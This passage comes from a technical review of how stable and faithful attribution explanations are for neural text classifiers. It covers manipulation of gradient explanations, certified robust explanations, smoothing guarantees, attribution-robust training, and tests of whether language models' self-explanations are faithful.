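Basu and Chakraborty object that F-Fidelity tests how the model would behave if it could handle damaged texts, while an auditor needs to know about the model in use. Their own test needs no training and takes about 15 minutes per model and dataset on one high-end consumer graphics card. They estimate that fine-tuning takes hours.

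Their argument is strong when someone has to explain a decision a particular model has already made. If a company rejected an applicant because of one word, a copy that no longer depends on that word would hide the fault. However, users don't normally submit texts with 80% of the words missing, so testing the original model on such texts doesn't show how it behaves in normal use. Filler doesn't solve this problem. Basu and Chakraborty call it an in-distribution alternative to deletion, but the result in their own example, "gorgeous a seductive an", is unlikely to resemble anything in a model's training data.

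Supporters of adapted models answer that without adaptation, the tester measures how a model reacts to nonsense. This argument is most convincing when the adapted model is also the one in use, as Hase and colleagues and the 2023 paper by Madsen and colleagues propose. The explanation then describes the model that makes the decisions, though that model is slightly less accurate. A fine-tuned copy used only for testing is harder to defend, because it can match the original's labels without reaching them in the same way. A tester could at least compare the two models' confidence and explanations on whole texts, and discard the copy if they differ much.

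A tester who can only send texts to a company's model and read the scores it returns can't retrain it, block its attention or insert zero embeddings. The tester can still use deletion, infill and filler, and can compare the explanation's words with random ones. If the explanation beats random words under deletion but not under filler, the tester has to report both results, because the test can't show which one is right.

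## Whether a changed explanation is the explainer's fault or a true report of the model

When an edit doesn't change the label, the explanation can still change for three reasons. The explainer may be noisy, as LIME is when it draws new random deletions on each run. The model may now rely on different words to reach the same label. Or the edit may have changed the meaning, as when a substitution search swaps one politician's name for another. Noise is a fault in the explainer, but in the other two cases a faithful explanation may have to change. A stability score counts all three as instability.

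Running the explainer repeatedly on unedited text measures its random variation, and human readers can reject edits that change the meaning. It is much harder to tell whether an edit changed which words the model relied on, because nobody can observe this directly in a neural network.

### A synonym that shifts the evidence

Suppose a classifier adds up each word's support for the positive label and converts the total, *s*, into a confidence of 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). "Gorgeous" adds 2.0 and "high-spirited" adds 1.0, but "resplendent", which was rare in the training data, adds only 0.5. "A gorgeous, high-spirited musical" has a total support of 3.0 and a confidence of 0.95. Replacing "gorgeous" with "resplendent" lowers the support to 1.5 and the confidence to 0.82. The label is still positive, but "high-spirited" now contributes most of the support.

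A tester could exclude this case because the confidence fell, but real networks can weigh a word differently depending on its neighbours. Suppose a second version of the classifier counts 2.5 for "high-spirited" whenever "resplendent" is present. The edited text then has a support of 3.0, the same as the original. The last two columns give the leave-one-out scores.

| Text | Confidence | "gorgeous" or "resplendent" | "high-spirited" |
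|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Edited, fixed weights | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Edited, weights depend on neighbours | 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.33 |

The top word changes in both versions, as it should. In the second version, the model's confidence is the same before and after the edit, so checking the output would not reveal that the evidence had shifted. This correct change would still count as an explainer failure in a flip rate.

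### Why gradients move

Ghorbani and colleagues traced unstable gradients to sharp bends in the model's output surface. Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, give a bound for small steps:

$$\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert \le \delta}\lVert \nabla f(x) - \nabla f(x')\rVert \;\le\; \delta\,\max_i |\xi_i|$$

The eigenvalues ξᵢ of the matrix of second derivatives measure how sharply the surface bends in different directions, and δ is the largest step allowed. If the largest eigenvalue is 50, a step of 0.01 can change the gradient by up to 0.5.

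A tiny change in the input can make the gradient jump if it crosses a kink in the function. Take *f*(*x*, *y*) = max(*x*, *y*). At (1.00, 0.99) the output is 1.00 and the gradient is (1, 0), so *x* receives all the attribution. At (0.99, 1.00) the output is still 1.00, but the gradient is (0, 1), so all the attribution moves to *y*. Many networks use ReLU units, which leave positive values unchanged and set negative ones to zero, and these units create many such kinks in the network's output.

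Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, used this property to give photographs whatever explanation they wanted. They adjusted the pixels to minimise

$$\lVert h(x_{adv}) - h^t\rVert^2 + \gamma\,\lVert g(x_{adv}) - g(x)\rVert^2$$

where *h* is the explanation, *hᵗ* the explanation they were aiming for, *g* the network's output and γ the weight they put on keeping that output constant. A barely altered picture of a dog received the explanation of a picture of a cat. In another case, the highlighted pixels spelled out that someone had manipulated the explanation. They tried six explainers on 100 images each. Every image kept its label, and the outputs typically changed by about 0.001.

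Their theory starts from the set of all inputs with the same output, which forms a surface. The gradient always points at right angles to this surface, so its direction changes only where the surface bends. With *n* for the gradient scaled to length 1,

$$\lVert n(p) - n(p_0)\rVert \;\le\; |\lambda_{max}|\; d_g(p, p_0)$$

where λₘₐₓ is the sharpest curvature nearby and *d*_g is the shortest distance between the two inputs along the surface. That distance can be much longer than the straight line between them, so the bound allows very different explanations for two nearly identical images.

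Both bounds give the most a gradient could change, and the actual change may be smaller. They are less informative for text than for images, because replacing a word moves its embedding much further than an invisible change moves a pixel, and the curvature at the original text may not hold at the new one. Neither bound covers LIME or leave-one-out, which do not use gradients.

The explainer can still be at fault even though the curvature belongs to the model. In the example with max(*x*, *y*), the gradient correctly gives the slope at each point, but a user would probably want to know that both inputs were high. Dombrowski and colleagues recovered the original explanations of their altered images by smoothing the model's kinks when they computed the explanation, without changing the classifier's predictions. A different explainer would therefore have been much harder to manipulate on the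 same model.

### The dispute over logic traps

Ju and colleagues argue that stability tests fall into a logic trap. The tests count a changed explanation against the explainer, but the explanation may have changed because the model's reasoning did. Requiring the model to keep the same label does little to prevent this error, since a two-label classifier that reasoned at random would keep its label half the time. Networks are also known to change their labels after edits that people hardly notice, so their reasoning presumably changes after such edits too.

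To show that this happens, they needed a model whose evidence they could see without an explainer, so they trained a two-stage model. An extractor selects some of the words from the whole text, and a classifier receives only those words. On film-review sentences, the model selected 20% of the words and was right 85.6% of the time. They then searched for synonym substitutions that kept the label but changed the selection as much as possible, counting a synonym as the same word as the one it replaced.

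With 10% of the words replaced, the overlap between the two selections, measured by the F1 score (1 for identical sets), was 0.32, and the selections had no word in common in 31.8% of sentences. With 20% replaced, the overlap was 0.18, and 50.5% of sentences had no word in common between the selections. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, where the model selected 40% of the words, the overlap ranged from 0.37 to 0.52.

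These figures prove that a model can keep its label while switching the words it relies on, but they are weaker evidence of how often an ordinary classifier does so. A model that must either keep or drop each word can switch between two nearly equal words after a tiny change in how it weighs them, while BERT can go on using both. A model can also switch words without changing its reasoning. A classifier that looks for any word of praise applies the same rule whether it receives "gorgeous" or "high-spirited". Finally, the search looked for the worst case, so the figures don't describe the effect of a typical synonym.

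The same six researchers published the opposite view a year later. Yang and colleagues call an explainer unstable if a small edit produces a quite different explanation without changing the text's meaning or the model's output. In their example, changing "fine acting" to "refined acting" altered the gradient explanation of a positive review. On a single BERT model, they found that explanations changed much more with some explainers than with others. If changes in the model's reasoning were the only cause, explanations from faithful explainers should all have changed to a similar degree. The differences are evidence that the explainer matters, but they are not conclusive because the search chose different edits for each explainer.

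The general defence of stability tests is that similar inputs with similar outputs should get similar explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg state this only as an assumption behind other people's tests and leave its merits for later discussion. They also warn against using it to reject explainers outright. An explanation simplifies the model, so it will always be wrong on some inputs, and a search for counterexamples will always succeed. They would rather measure how faithful an explainer is on particular models, tasks and kinds of input.

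The invented classifier breaks the assumption, since its two texts are close and its outputs identical. One could save the principle by requiring the model's internal state to be similar as well. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, turn this idea into a score. They divide the change in the explanation by the change in the model's internal representation:

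$$\mathrm{RRS} = \max_{x'} \frac{\left\lVert \dfrac{e_x - e_{x'}}{e_x}\right\rVert}{\max\!\left(\left\lVert \dfrac{L_x - L_{x'}}{L_x}\right\rVert,\; \epsilon\right)}$$

Here *e* is the explanation, *L* is the representation and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The maximum is taken over nearby inputs *x'* with the same label, and a high value means the explainer is unstable. Another version, for models whose internals are hidden, divides by the change in the model's output before it is converted to a label.

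The output version would wrongly rate leave-one-out as unstable on the second invented classifier, because the explanation changes and the output doesn't. The representation version could avoid this mistake, but it can make a bad explainer look stable. A synonym may change many internal values that don't affect the label, and those changes enlarge the denominator. Dividing by the original scores is also awkward for text, where many words score close to zero. Agarwal and colleagues tested the stability scores on tables of personal data, such as credit records, and found that SmoothGrad was the most stable explainer.

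Ju and colleagues suggest testing explainers on models trained to resist small edits, and leaving out predictions with low confidence. A robust model should change its reasoning less often, which makes a changed explanation stronger evidence against the explainer. But the result applies to the robust model, which may not be the model a company uses. Leaving out uncertain predictions would not help with the invented classifier, which is 95% confident both times.

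### Adding noise to the outputs instead of the text

Tang, Chen and Ji (2022), in *Identifying the Source of Vulnerability in Explanation Discrepancy*, tried to determine whether the model or the explainer causes explanations to change. They bypassed the model by adding random noise to its output probabilities and giving the altered probabilities to LIME and two explainers based on Shapley values. For comparison, they added noise to the word embeddings, so that it passed through the model first. They chose the noise levels so that accuracy was similar in both conditions. The tests covered three kinds of network, including BERT, and four datasets.

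Adding noise to the embeddings lowered both the rank correlation between explanations and the overlap of the top five words, but adding noise to the outputs changed neither, even at the highest noise level. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model is probably the main source of fragile explanations.

The complete absence of an effect is suspicious. Their formula for the altered probability of label *k* amounts to

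$$\tilde p_k = \frac{p_k + \varepsilon_k}{1 + \sum_i \varepsilon_i}$$

where the ε values are the noise. LIME needs a probability for every damaged copy of the text. If all the copies receive the same noise, the formula only shifts and rescales their probabilities. Every LIME score is then multiplied by the same number, and as long as that number is positive, the ranking cannot change. The experiment would have produced its result by algebra.

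Fresh noise for each copy should have made the ranking worse. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.5 to 1.0 and LIME used 200 copies, so the error in each score would be very roughly 0.07 to 0.14, enough to reorder the many words that score near zero. The formula doesn't show whether the noise was fresh for each copy or identical for all of them, but identical noise explains the flat results more easily.

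Tang and colleagues support their conclusion with the condition number of LIME's linear system, which limits how much an error in the probabilities can be amplified in the scores. This number was between 5 and 7 in 500 simulations of 20-word sentences, and mostly below 13 for sentences of up to 40 words. They cite 30 as the level at which problems begin. But the film reviews in their main results average 268 words, so with 200 copies LIME has more scores to estimate than data points. The simulations don't cover that case.

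Even a sound version of this experiment could not rule out the explainer as the cause of a changed explanation. LIME selects which fragments of the text to send to the model. If an edit changes the model's responses to those fragments but not its handling of the whole text, the scores change because LIME relied on the fragments. Adding noise to the outputs can't reveal this. The experiment also included no gradient explainers or real word substitutions.

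### Different explanations from nearly equivalent models

Another approach is to keep the text fixed and change the model. Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, trained pairs of classifiers that shared the same data, architecture and training schedule and differed only in the random starting values of the layers on top of a pretrained encoder. Across four encoders, including BERT and RoBERTa, and four datasets, the two models in a pair gave the same label to 88% to 98% of texts.

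They then compared the top quarter of tokens in the two models' explanations, using only texts on which both models gave the same label. For comparison, they replaced a trained model's top layers with random ones and explained the resulting model. The table gives the average Jaccard overlap, which would be about 14% for two random selections.

| Explainer | Two trained models | Trained model and copy with random top layers |
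|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated Gradients | 56% | 50% |
| Kernel SHAP | 65% | 29% |

For one review sentence, both models predicted "positive", but their explanations overlapped by only 20%. One explanation included "substance", "coloring" and "movie", while the other included "heart" and "suspense". The averages are less alarming, since a Jaccard index of 56% means the two lists share about 72% of their tokens.

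Zafar and colleagues treat the paired models as almost functionally equivalent and blame the explainers for differences between their explanations. They cite implementation invariance, a requirement from Sundararajan and colleagues that two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions. Agreement on most test labels is a much weaker condition. Integrated Gradients satisfies the requirement by design, because it uses only a baseline and the function that the network computes. If its scores for two models differ by more than the small error in approximating the integral, the models compute different functions. Kernel SHAP and SmoothGrad take random samples, so noise may explain part of the differences in their scores.

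Jacovi and Goldberg describe a looser assumption that would count against the explainers: two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. This is doubtful for text. As Zafar and colleagues point out, a favourable review often contains several words of praise, and each may be enough for the label. Two models that make the same predictions can therefore learn to rely on different words.

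Randomizing the top layers gives clearer evidence against some explainers. It destroys what the classifier learned in those layers, yet gradient saliency explanations of the trained model and its randomized copy overlapped slightly more than those of two trained models. Some overlap is expected because the copy keeps the trained model's encoder, but an explanation that hardly depends on the classification layers cannot reveal much about how they reach a label. By contrast, the overlap for Kernel SHAP fell to 29%.

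Zafar and colleagues also object that explanations of the randomised models beat random word orders in a removal test. A faithful explainer should produce this result, because a network with random layers still responds more to some words than to others.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that some disagreement between retrained models is unavoidable. Suppose two features carry nearly the same information, and training can produce one good model that relies more on the first and another that relies more on the second. A faithful ranking must order the features differently for each model, a ranking that is stable under retraining must use the same order for both, and a complete ranking can't declare a tie. No ranking can therefore be faithful, stable and complete. They checked the proof by computer and found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public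 datasets they surveyed.

They get around this by averaging SHAP scores over at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties between interchangeable features. The average describes the training procedure, so it doesn't help a person who wants to know why one deployed model rejected an application. The theorem concerns retraining and rankings over a whole dataset, not edits to a single text, but it shows that an explainer can give conflicting explanations of two models and be correct about both. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* calls this explanatory multiplicity and responds by giving every model from the same training procedure a fixed set of concepts for its explanations.

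### Recent attempts to separate the causes

Marjanović, Augenstein and Lioma (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Model Instability on Explanations and Uncertainty*, ran the experiment with seven kinds of noise on five small models. They used only gradient explainers, reasoning that LIME builds an approximation of the model while gradients come from the model itself, so unstable gradients should reflect an unstable model. However, Integrated Gradients was the most robust explainer overall, though only on the smaller models. Because every explainer was tested with the same edits and models, the choice of explainer must have affected the results, which limits their argument.

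*Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (2026) compares SHAP explanations of original and paraphrased reviews on BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT. Its stability score was 9% to 23% lower for the paraphrases in all twelve comparisons. The paper attributes the drop to less stable SHAP values even when the label stays the same, but a paraphrase can change the review's meaning, how the model reaches its prediction, or both.

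Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, come closer to a real separation, though only for images. Their explainer follows a path from a baseline to the input, as Integrated Gradients does. At each step it divides the change in output among the features, with weights *w*ᵢ that depend on the squared gradients. When someone alters the input slightly, the score of feature *i* changes by approximately

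$$\Delta\phi_i \approx \int_0^1 w_i\,\Delta\dot f\,dt + \int_0^1 \Delta w_i\,\dot f\,dt$$

where *ḟ* is the rate at which the output changes along the path. They call the first integral the model response, and regard its bound as the change that a faithful method should reflect. The second is the weight variation. A setting called the temperature evens out the weights and so reduces this second part. On average, their explainer was about 47 times as stable as the next-best method, with almost the same scores on removal tests.

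The split between model response and weight variation doesn't match the split between model and explainer. In the example with max(*x*, *y*), the output rises at the same rate along the straight paths from zero to (1.00, 0.99) and to (0.99, 1.00). The model response is therefore zero, although the input that sets the output has changed from *x* to *y*. All of the change in the explanation counts as weight variation, which a high temperature suppresses. The theory assumes a surface without kinks, but rounding this one off slightly would make little difference. Myana and colleagues acknowledge that the weights carry the information that distinguishes features. At a very high temperature, every feature would get an equal share, so the explanation would be perfectly stable but useless.

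### An experiment that could separate them

None of these studies compares the change in an explanation with a known change in the evidence. A tester could do this with a model trained on planted clues, like the ones Zhou and Shah used to check explainers. The steps would be:

1. Train a classifier on texts in which chosen words determine the label, and confirm by trying every combination of them that it learned the intended rule.
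2. Make one set of substitutions that leaves the rule's evidence alone, and another that keeps the label but moves the evidence to a different word.
3. Run the explainer several times on each text to measure its noise.
4. Count how often the top word changes when the evidence didn't, and how often it stays the same when the evidence moved.

The two error rates in step 4 would show when an explainer is stable only because it ignores the model. Such an explainer would make few errors of the first kind and many of the second.

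For a deployed model with no known rule, the tester could exchange the explanations. Let *E* be the explanation of the original text *s*, and *E′* the explanation of the edited text *s̃*, with a record of which words correspond. Let *c*(*E*, *s*) be the fall in confidence after removing from *s* the words that *E* ranks highest. Then

$$D = \bigl[c(E,s) - c(E',s)\bigr] + \bigl[c(E',\tilde s) - c(E,\tilde s)\bigr]$$

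measures how much better each explanation does on its own text than on the other. If the model responds to both texts in the same way, the brackets cancel and *D* is zero, however much the explanation changed. In the second invented classifier, removing one word gives 0.15 + 0.11, or 0.26, so the explanation was right to change.

If the tester deletes only one word, leave-one-out can never get a negative *D*, so deleting several words or using filler would be fairer. The tester would also have to repeat the calculation with more than one removal method.

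## Guarantees and training methods for stable explanations

A search for damaging edits tries only some of the possible edits, so the worst one it finds gives a lower bound on the largest possible change in the explanation. If the search finds none, that is only weak evidence that the explanation is stable. A guarantee is a proof that covers every edit of a stated kind, and it gives an upper bound on that change.

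Proofs about neural networks are hard to obtain, and most of the work on text proves only that the model's label stays the same as long as certain words stay in place. This is easier to prove than a stable ranking of words.

### The smallest set of words that fixes the label

La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues (2021), in *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*, treat an explanation as a set of words, without scores. A set *E* is a robust explanation of a text *t* if

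$$\forall x' \in \mathcal{B}_E(t):\quad M(x') = M(x)$$

where *x* holds the text's embeddings and *M* gives the model's label. The region 𝓑_E(*t*) contains every version of the text in which the words in *E* keep their embeddings and each other word moves anywhere within a bounded region around its own. The whole text always meets this condition, so La Malfa and colleagues look for the set with the lowest cost, usually the one with the fewest words. They call it an optimal robust explanation.

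The bounded region can be a ball of radius ε around the word's embedding, or the smallest box that contains the embeddings of its *k* nearest neighbours. The experiments mostly used boxes, because *k* was easier to interpret than ε and proofs ran faster with boxes.

One of their two algorithms works as follows:

1. Start with an empty explanation.
2. Ask a verifier, a program that proves facts about neural networks, whether moving the words outside the explanation can change the label.
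3. If it can, the verifier returns an example. Record which words moved in it, since every robust explanation must hold at least one of them in place.
4. Choose the smallest set that contains at least one word from every recorded group, and return to step 2.
5. Stop when the verifier proves that the label cannot change.

No smaller set can be robust, because it would miss a recorded group. To speed up the search, La Malfa and colleagues added attacks that change the label by moving as few words as possible, since smaller groups rule out more candidate explanations. Their other algorithm searches for the largest set of words that can move freely without changing the label, and the remaining words form the explanation.

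The models had at most six layers and 20,000 parameters, and each word's embedding was five numbers long. BERT has over 5,000 times as many parameters. The texts were 40 examples from each of three datasets of film reviews and tweets, with 10 to 100 words per text. Run times still varied widely. For "insanely hilarious!", the first algorithm took 88 seconds without the added attacks and 9 seconds with them, and the second took 48 seconds. On a tweet about doing chores, the first reached its two-hour limit without the attacks and took 25 minutes with them, while the second finished in under half a second.

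Larger regions can also make the explanations useless. For the review "the gorgeously elaborate continuation of the lord of the rings", the smallest robust explanation was already the whole text at ε = 0.1.

### What a fixed label leaves open

An optimal robust explanation is an unranked set of words, so the proof cannot rule out a change in the top word. The set can also change. Suppose the regions in the two-adjective classifier are large enough to turn either adjective into a neutral word. Holding either "gorgeous" or "high-spirited" in place keeps the confidence at 0.9, so each is an optimal one-word explanation and the algorithm may return either. After an edit, each changed word also has a new region, so the old set may no longer be robust for the new text.

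A region of embedding space also differs from a list of synonyms. La Malfa and colleagues trained the embeddings on the sentiment task, which draws words with similar sentiment together whether or not they mean the same thing. A synonym may therefore lie outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. Most points inside the box don't correspond to any word, so the algorithm may add words to an explanation to guard against inputs that no text could produce. The proof covers only replacements, so it doesn't apply when a word is deleted, which shifts all the later ones.

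This affects the comparison with Anchors, an explainer that looks for a set of words that keeps the label the same under nearly all random replacements of the other words. On fully connected networks, the label stayed the same under 99.6% of random replacements for film reviews and 97.5% for tweets, but only 12.5% and 7.5% of these explanations were robust throughout the boxes. On convolutional networks, the robust shares were zero and 5.4%. A high average is therefore weak evidence about the worst case. The contrast probably exaggerates the danger to real texts, though, because Anchors draws real words from a language model, while a box also includes points between words. Testing the real neighbouring words inside each box would show how many of the failures a person could reproduce.

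The method is more useful for finding words that affect the label but should not. A tester can forbid a word from appearing in the explanation, and if no robust explanation remains, perturbing that word alone can change the label. For the text "Whether or not you are enlightened by any of Derrida", for example, there was no robust explanation without the word "Derrida".

### Averaging the model over masked texts

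Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, obtained guarantees for much larger models by changing the model. They too reduce an explanation to a set of words, such as the top quarter of SHAP's ranking. They call the explanation stable if the label the model predicts from those words alone stays the same when other words are added back. Stability in this sense does not measure how much the explanation itself changes.

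Their smoothed model averages the original model *h* over randomly masked copies of the text:

$$f(x) = \mathbb{E}_{s}\bigl[h(x \odot s)\bigr], \qquad \Pr(s_i = 1) = \lambda$$

Here *s* is a random mask that keeps each word with probability λ, and ⊙ applies the mask to the text. Returning one word to the input makes no difference in the copies that mask it, so it can change each label's probability by at most λ. If *g*_A and *g*_B are the smoothed model's highest and second-highest label probabilities on the explanation's words, the label survives the return of any *r* words up to

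$$r = \frac{g_A - g_B}{2\lambda}$$

The 2 is there because each word could lower the first probability by λ and raise the second by λ.

The proof works for any explainer and any classifier with outputs between 0 and 1, and it doesn't require words to be masked independently. With independent masking, computing the exact average for a 20-word tweet would take about a million model calls. Xue and colleagues instead derive the whole mask from one random number and a fixed offset for each word. This leaves only 64 possible masks, so 64 calls give the exact average.

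The guarantee covers few words. The gap between two probabilities is at most 1, so *r* cannot exceed 1/(2λ), which is one word at λ = 1/2 and four at λ = 1/8. Even these limits are hard to reach with short texts. Suppose a two-label model is certain of its label whenever it receives any of an explanation's five words, and undecided on a blank text. With independent masks and λ = 1/8, 51% of the copies are blank. The gap is then 0.49 and *r* is 1.95, so the guarantee covers only one returning word instead of four.

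Xue and colleagues tested two image models and a RoBERTa model that classifies the sentiment of tweets, after training all three further on masked inputs. Accuracy fell as λ fell, but it fell less for RoBERTa and the image transformer than for the other image model, an older type of network. SHAP tended to need the fewest words or image patches for a guarantee and gradient saliency the most, though Xue and colleagues don't consider the differences decisive.

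They also attacked the smoothed models directly. On images, the label often stayed the same even when the attack tried restoring up to half of the input, far more than the proof covers. They conclude that the guarantee is conservative. This is probably true, but a failed attack doesn't prove it, because a better attack might succeed closer to the proven limit.

The guarantee applies to the smoothed model, so a company that wants it has to use that model for its decisions, each of which takes 64 model calls. The guarantee covers only masking, so a synonym or a typo can still change the smoothed model's label no matter how large *r* is.

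### A statistical guarantee for the original model

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, drop the requirement that no addition may change the label. They measure how often the label survives when up to *r* randomly chosen words return:

$$\tau_r = \Pr_{\alpha' \sim \Delta_r(\alpha)}\bigl[f(x \odot \alpha') \cong f(x \odot \alpha)\bigr]$$

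where α marks the explanation's words, Δ_r(α) is the set of all ways to add up to *r* others, and ≅ means that the label is the same. A tester estimates this rate by drawing *N* additions and counting. To be within ε of the true rate with probability 1 − δ, the tester needs

$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

With ε and δ both at 0.1, this comes to 150 model calls, regardless of the text's length. The method works on the original model without smoothing and needs no access to its internals.

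The weakness is that this test can miss rare failures. In a 40-token tweet with 10 tokens in the explanation, there are 4,526 ways to add at most three of the other 30. If the label stays the same in all 150 draws, the tester can be 90% confident that at most about 1.5% of the additions change it. Nearly 70 additions could therefore still change the label, and an attacker needs only one. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees are "statistical rather than robustly adversarial".

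Averaging over all 4,526 additions can also hide a systematic failure, because about 90% of them restore exactly three tokens. The rate could still be 99.3% if all 30 single-token additions changed the label. Jin and colleagues mention a stricter alternative in which the rate is measured separately for each number of added tokens and the lowest is reported.

They applied the method to RoBERTa on 10,653 texts from six tweet-classification tasks, using LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a newer gradient-based explainer, with a random choice of tokens as a baseline. On images, LIME and SHAP had the highest rates and every explainer beat the baseline. On text, the explainers were harder to tell apart, so although the measure takes little computation there, it has so far given little help in choosing an explainer.

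Mild smoothing, with λ at 0.5 or above, generally raised the rates without a large loss of accuracy. In support, Jin and colleagues prove that if 1 − *Q*/γ is a lower bound on the original model's rate, then 1 − λ*Q*/γ is a lower bound on the smoothed model's rate. *Q* measures how much the added words can change the output, and γ is the output's distance from the point where the label changes.

The proof in the May 2025 version has a gap because it omits interactions between an added word and a word already in the explanation. If the explanation is only "good", for example, and "not" is added back, their interaction changes the label. Including the missing terms makes *Q* larger but does not change the factor of λ. A bigger limitation is that the theorem keeps γ fixed, although averaging over masked copies may also move the output closer to a change of label.

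### Training a model for stable attributions

None of these guarantees covers the scores in an attribution. Training can target the scores directly, though without a proof. *FAR* (2020), a framework for images, extends adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs altered to make it fail. A simple objective of this kind is

$$\min_\theta\; \ell(x, y) + \mu \max_{\tilde x}\, d\bigl[A(\tilde x), A(x)\bigr]$$

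where θ stands for the model's parameters, ℓ is the ordinary penalty for wrong labels, *d* is the distance between two attributions, and *x̃* ranges over slightly altered inputs with the same label. A larger μ puts more weight on stability relative to accuracy, so a stability figure means little without the model's accuracy on unedited texts beside it.

Ivankay, Rigotti and Frossard (2023) applied this kind of training to medical text in *DARE*. They used 215,063 patient reviews of drugs, 1,852 cancer research abstracts, and hospital discharge summaries averaging about 2,500 words. To find substitute words that suit each field, they compared how often language models' top five guesses for a masked word included the original. On the cancer abstracts, the rate was 91% for a model trained on medical papers and 79% for ordinary BERT.

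They use a patient's review of the antidepressant Zoloft to illustrate the effect of training. For each model, the table shows the one-word edit that the search found, the cosine similarity between the explanations before and after the edit, and an automatic score for how close the original and edited texts are in medical meaning.

| Training | Edit | Similarity of explanations | Similarity of texts |
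|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | "happier" to "anything" | −0.32 | 0.99 |
| Adversarial | "happier" to "stronger" | −0.05 | 0.96 |
| For stable attributions | "sexual" to "nerve" | 0.79 | 0.93 |

All three models kept full confidence in the same rating. Adversarial training helped only slightly in this example, while training on the attributions helped a great deal. The search also needed a more noticeable edit against the third model, because the edit replaced one side effect with another.

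A single review can't show the average gain, but the thesis *Estimating and Improving the Robustness of Attributions in Text* reports that such training made attributions more robust than baseline methods did on three biomedical datasets. Both this result and the figure of 0.79 are still estimates from attacks. Such estimates can be too favourable when developers train and test with similar searches, because a model may learn to resist only the edits those searches tend to make.

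### Whether a steadier explanation is a more faithful one

The correct attributions are unknown, so *FAR* uses the model's own attribution on the unaltered input as the training target. If that attribution is wrong, training can preserve the error. The second term of the objective would be zero if every text received the same attribution, regardless of how the model made its predictions. The penalty for wrong labels discourages the model from ignoring its input, but it doesn't measure whether the attribution scores describe how the model uses the words.

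Smoothing provides direct evidence for this objection. Jin and colleagues measured the effect of mild smoothing on 200 tweets of at least 40 tokens, choosing the explanation's tokens at random. The label still became more stable, so the improvement could not have come from better explanations. The proof by Xue and colleagues also doesn't depend on which words the explanation contains. It applies the same formula to the whole text to guarantee that the label survives the removal of up to *r* words outside the explanation, so the guaranteed *r* is the same for SHAP's words as for random ones.

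However, smoothing can also make an explanation more informative. In the two-adjective classifier, leave-one-out gives both adjectives a score of zero. With λ = 1/2, at least one adjective remains in three-quarters of the masked copies, and the smoothed confidence is 0.8. Deleting one adjective lowers it to 0.7, so leave-one-out now gives each adjective a score of 0.1, showing that both matter. These scores are correct for the smoothed model, but they do not explain the original model's decisions, because deleting one adjective still changes nothing there.

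Attribution training can also improve the model itself. If it reduces the sharp bends in the output that make gradients unstable, the gradients hold over a wider range of inputs, and the steadier scores accurately describe a simpler model. Crothers and colleagues' mixed results from adversarial training don't show whether this happens, because their training targeted labels rather than attributions.

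A test with planted clues would give a clearer answer if it compared a model trained in the ordinary way with one trained for stable attributions. If the second model's explanations changed less under edits but highlighted the planted words no more often, the training would have improved only their stability.

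## Explanations that a language model gives of its own answers

A user can ask a language model why it called a review positive. The reply is a self-explanation, the model's own account of its answer. It takes at most one more model call, requires no access to the network's internals and usually reads well. However, the model generates it like any other text, by predicting likely next tokens, and nothing guarantees that it matches what produced the answer. Testers can check self-explanations with the same kinds of edits they use on attributions.

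### Redacting the words the model names

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, adapted the removal test to models that return only text, without probabilities. With invented replies, a test on the earlier film review could run as follows:

1. Open a session and ask, "Is this review positive, negative or neutral? If you can't tell, answer unknown." Add that the word "redacted" in brackets marks any missing words. For "a gorgeous, high-spirited musical", the model answers "positive".
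2. In the same session, ask, "Which words did your answer depend on?" The model lists "gorgeous" and "high-spirited".
3. Replace both words with the marker.
4. Open a new session and repeat the question from step 1 with the redacted review.
5. If the answer is still "positive", the explanation fails. If it is "unknown" or another label, the explanation passes.

The new session prevents the earlier exchange from influencing the second answer. Without the "unknown" option, some models refuse to choose a label when information is missing. In a variant, the model itself redacts the text.

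Madsen and colleagues tested five models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families on four datasets and found no type of explanation that was reliable across all models and datasets. On film reviews, Mistral did best at listing important words, Falcon 40B at redacting them and Llama 2 at proposing an edit that would change the answer.

One test of a model's explanation is to redact the words it names as important and check whether its label changes. A model could pass by listing every word, so Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, allowed only one. On 1,000 tweets, redacting the word that a 7-billion-parameter model named changed its label 12.4% of the time. Redacting the word that leave-one-out ranked highest changed it 34.2% of the time. Most tweets have no single word that decides the label,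 so the 12.4% should be compared with a ceiling of roughly 34%.

After the model was trained to name the leave-one-out word, its success rate on new tweets rose from 12.0% to 30.0%. Leave-one-out determined the correct answer in both training and testing, so part of the gain may be better imitation of that method. However, a 13-billion-parameter version trained only to name or redact words also became better at proposing edits.

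In this section, the flip rate is the share of texts whose label changes after an edit. Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, added controls that show a low flip rate can be misleading. On the sentence-pair task e-SNLI, masking every word changed none of the labels that Mistral and Llama 2 gave. The models favoured one label whatever the input, so no explanation could have identified words whose masking would change the label. The table gives the flip rates after Fayyaz and colleagues trained the models on the task.

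| Words masked | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named by the model | 16.3% | 33.0% | 22.3% |
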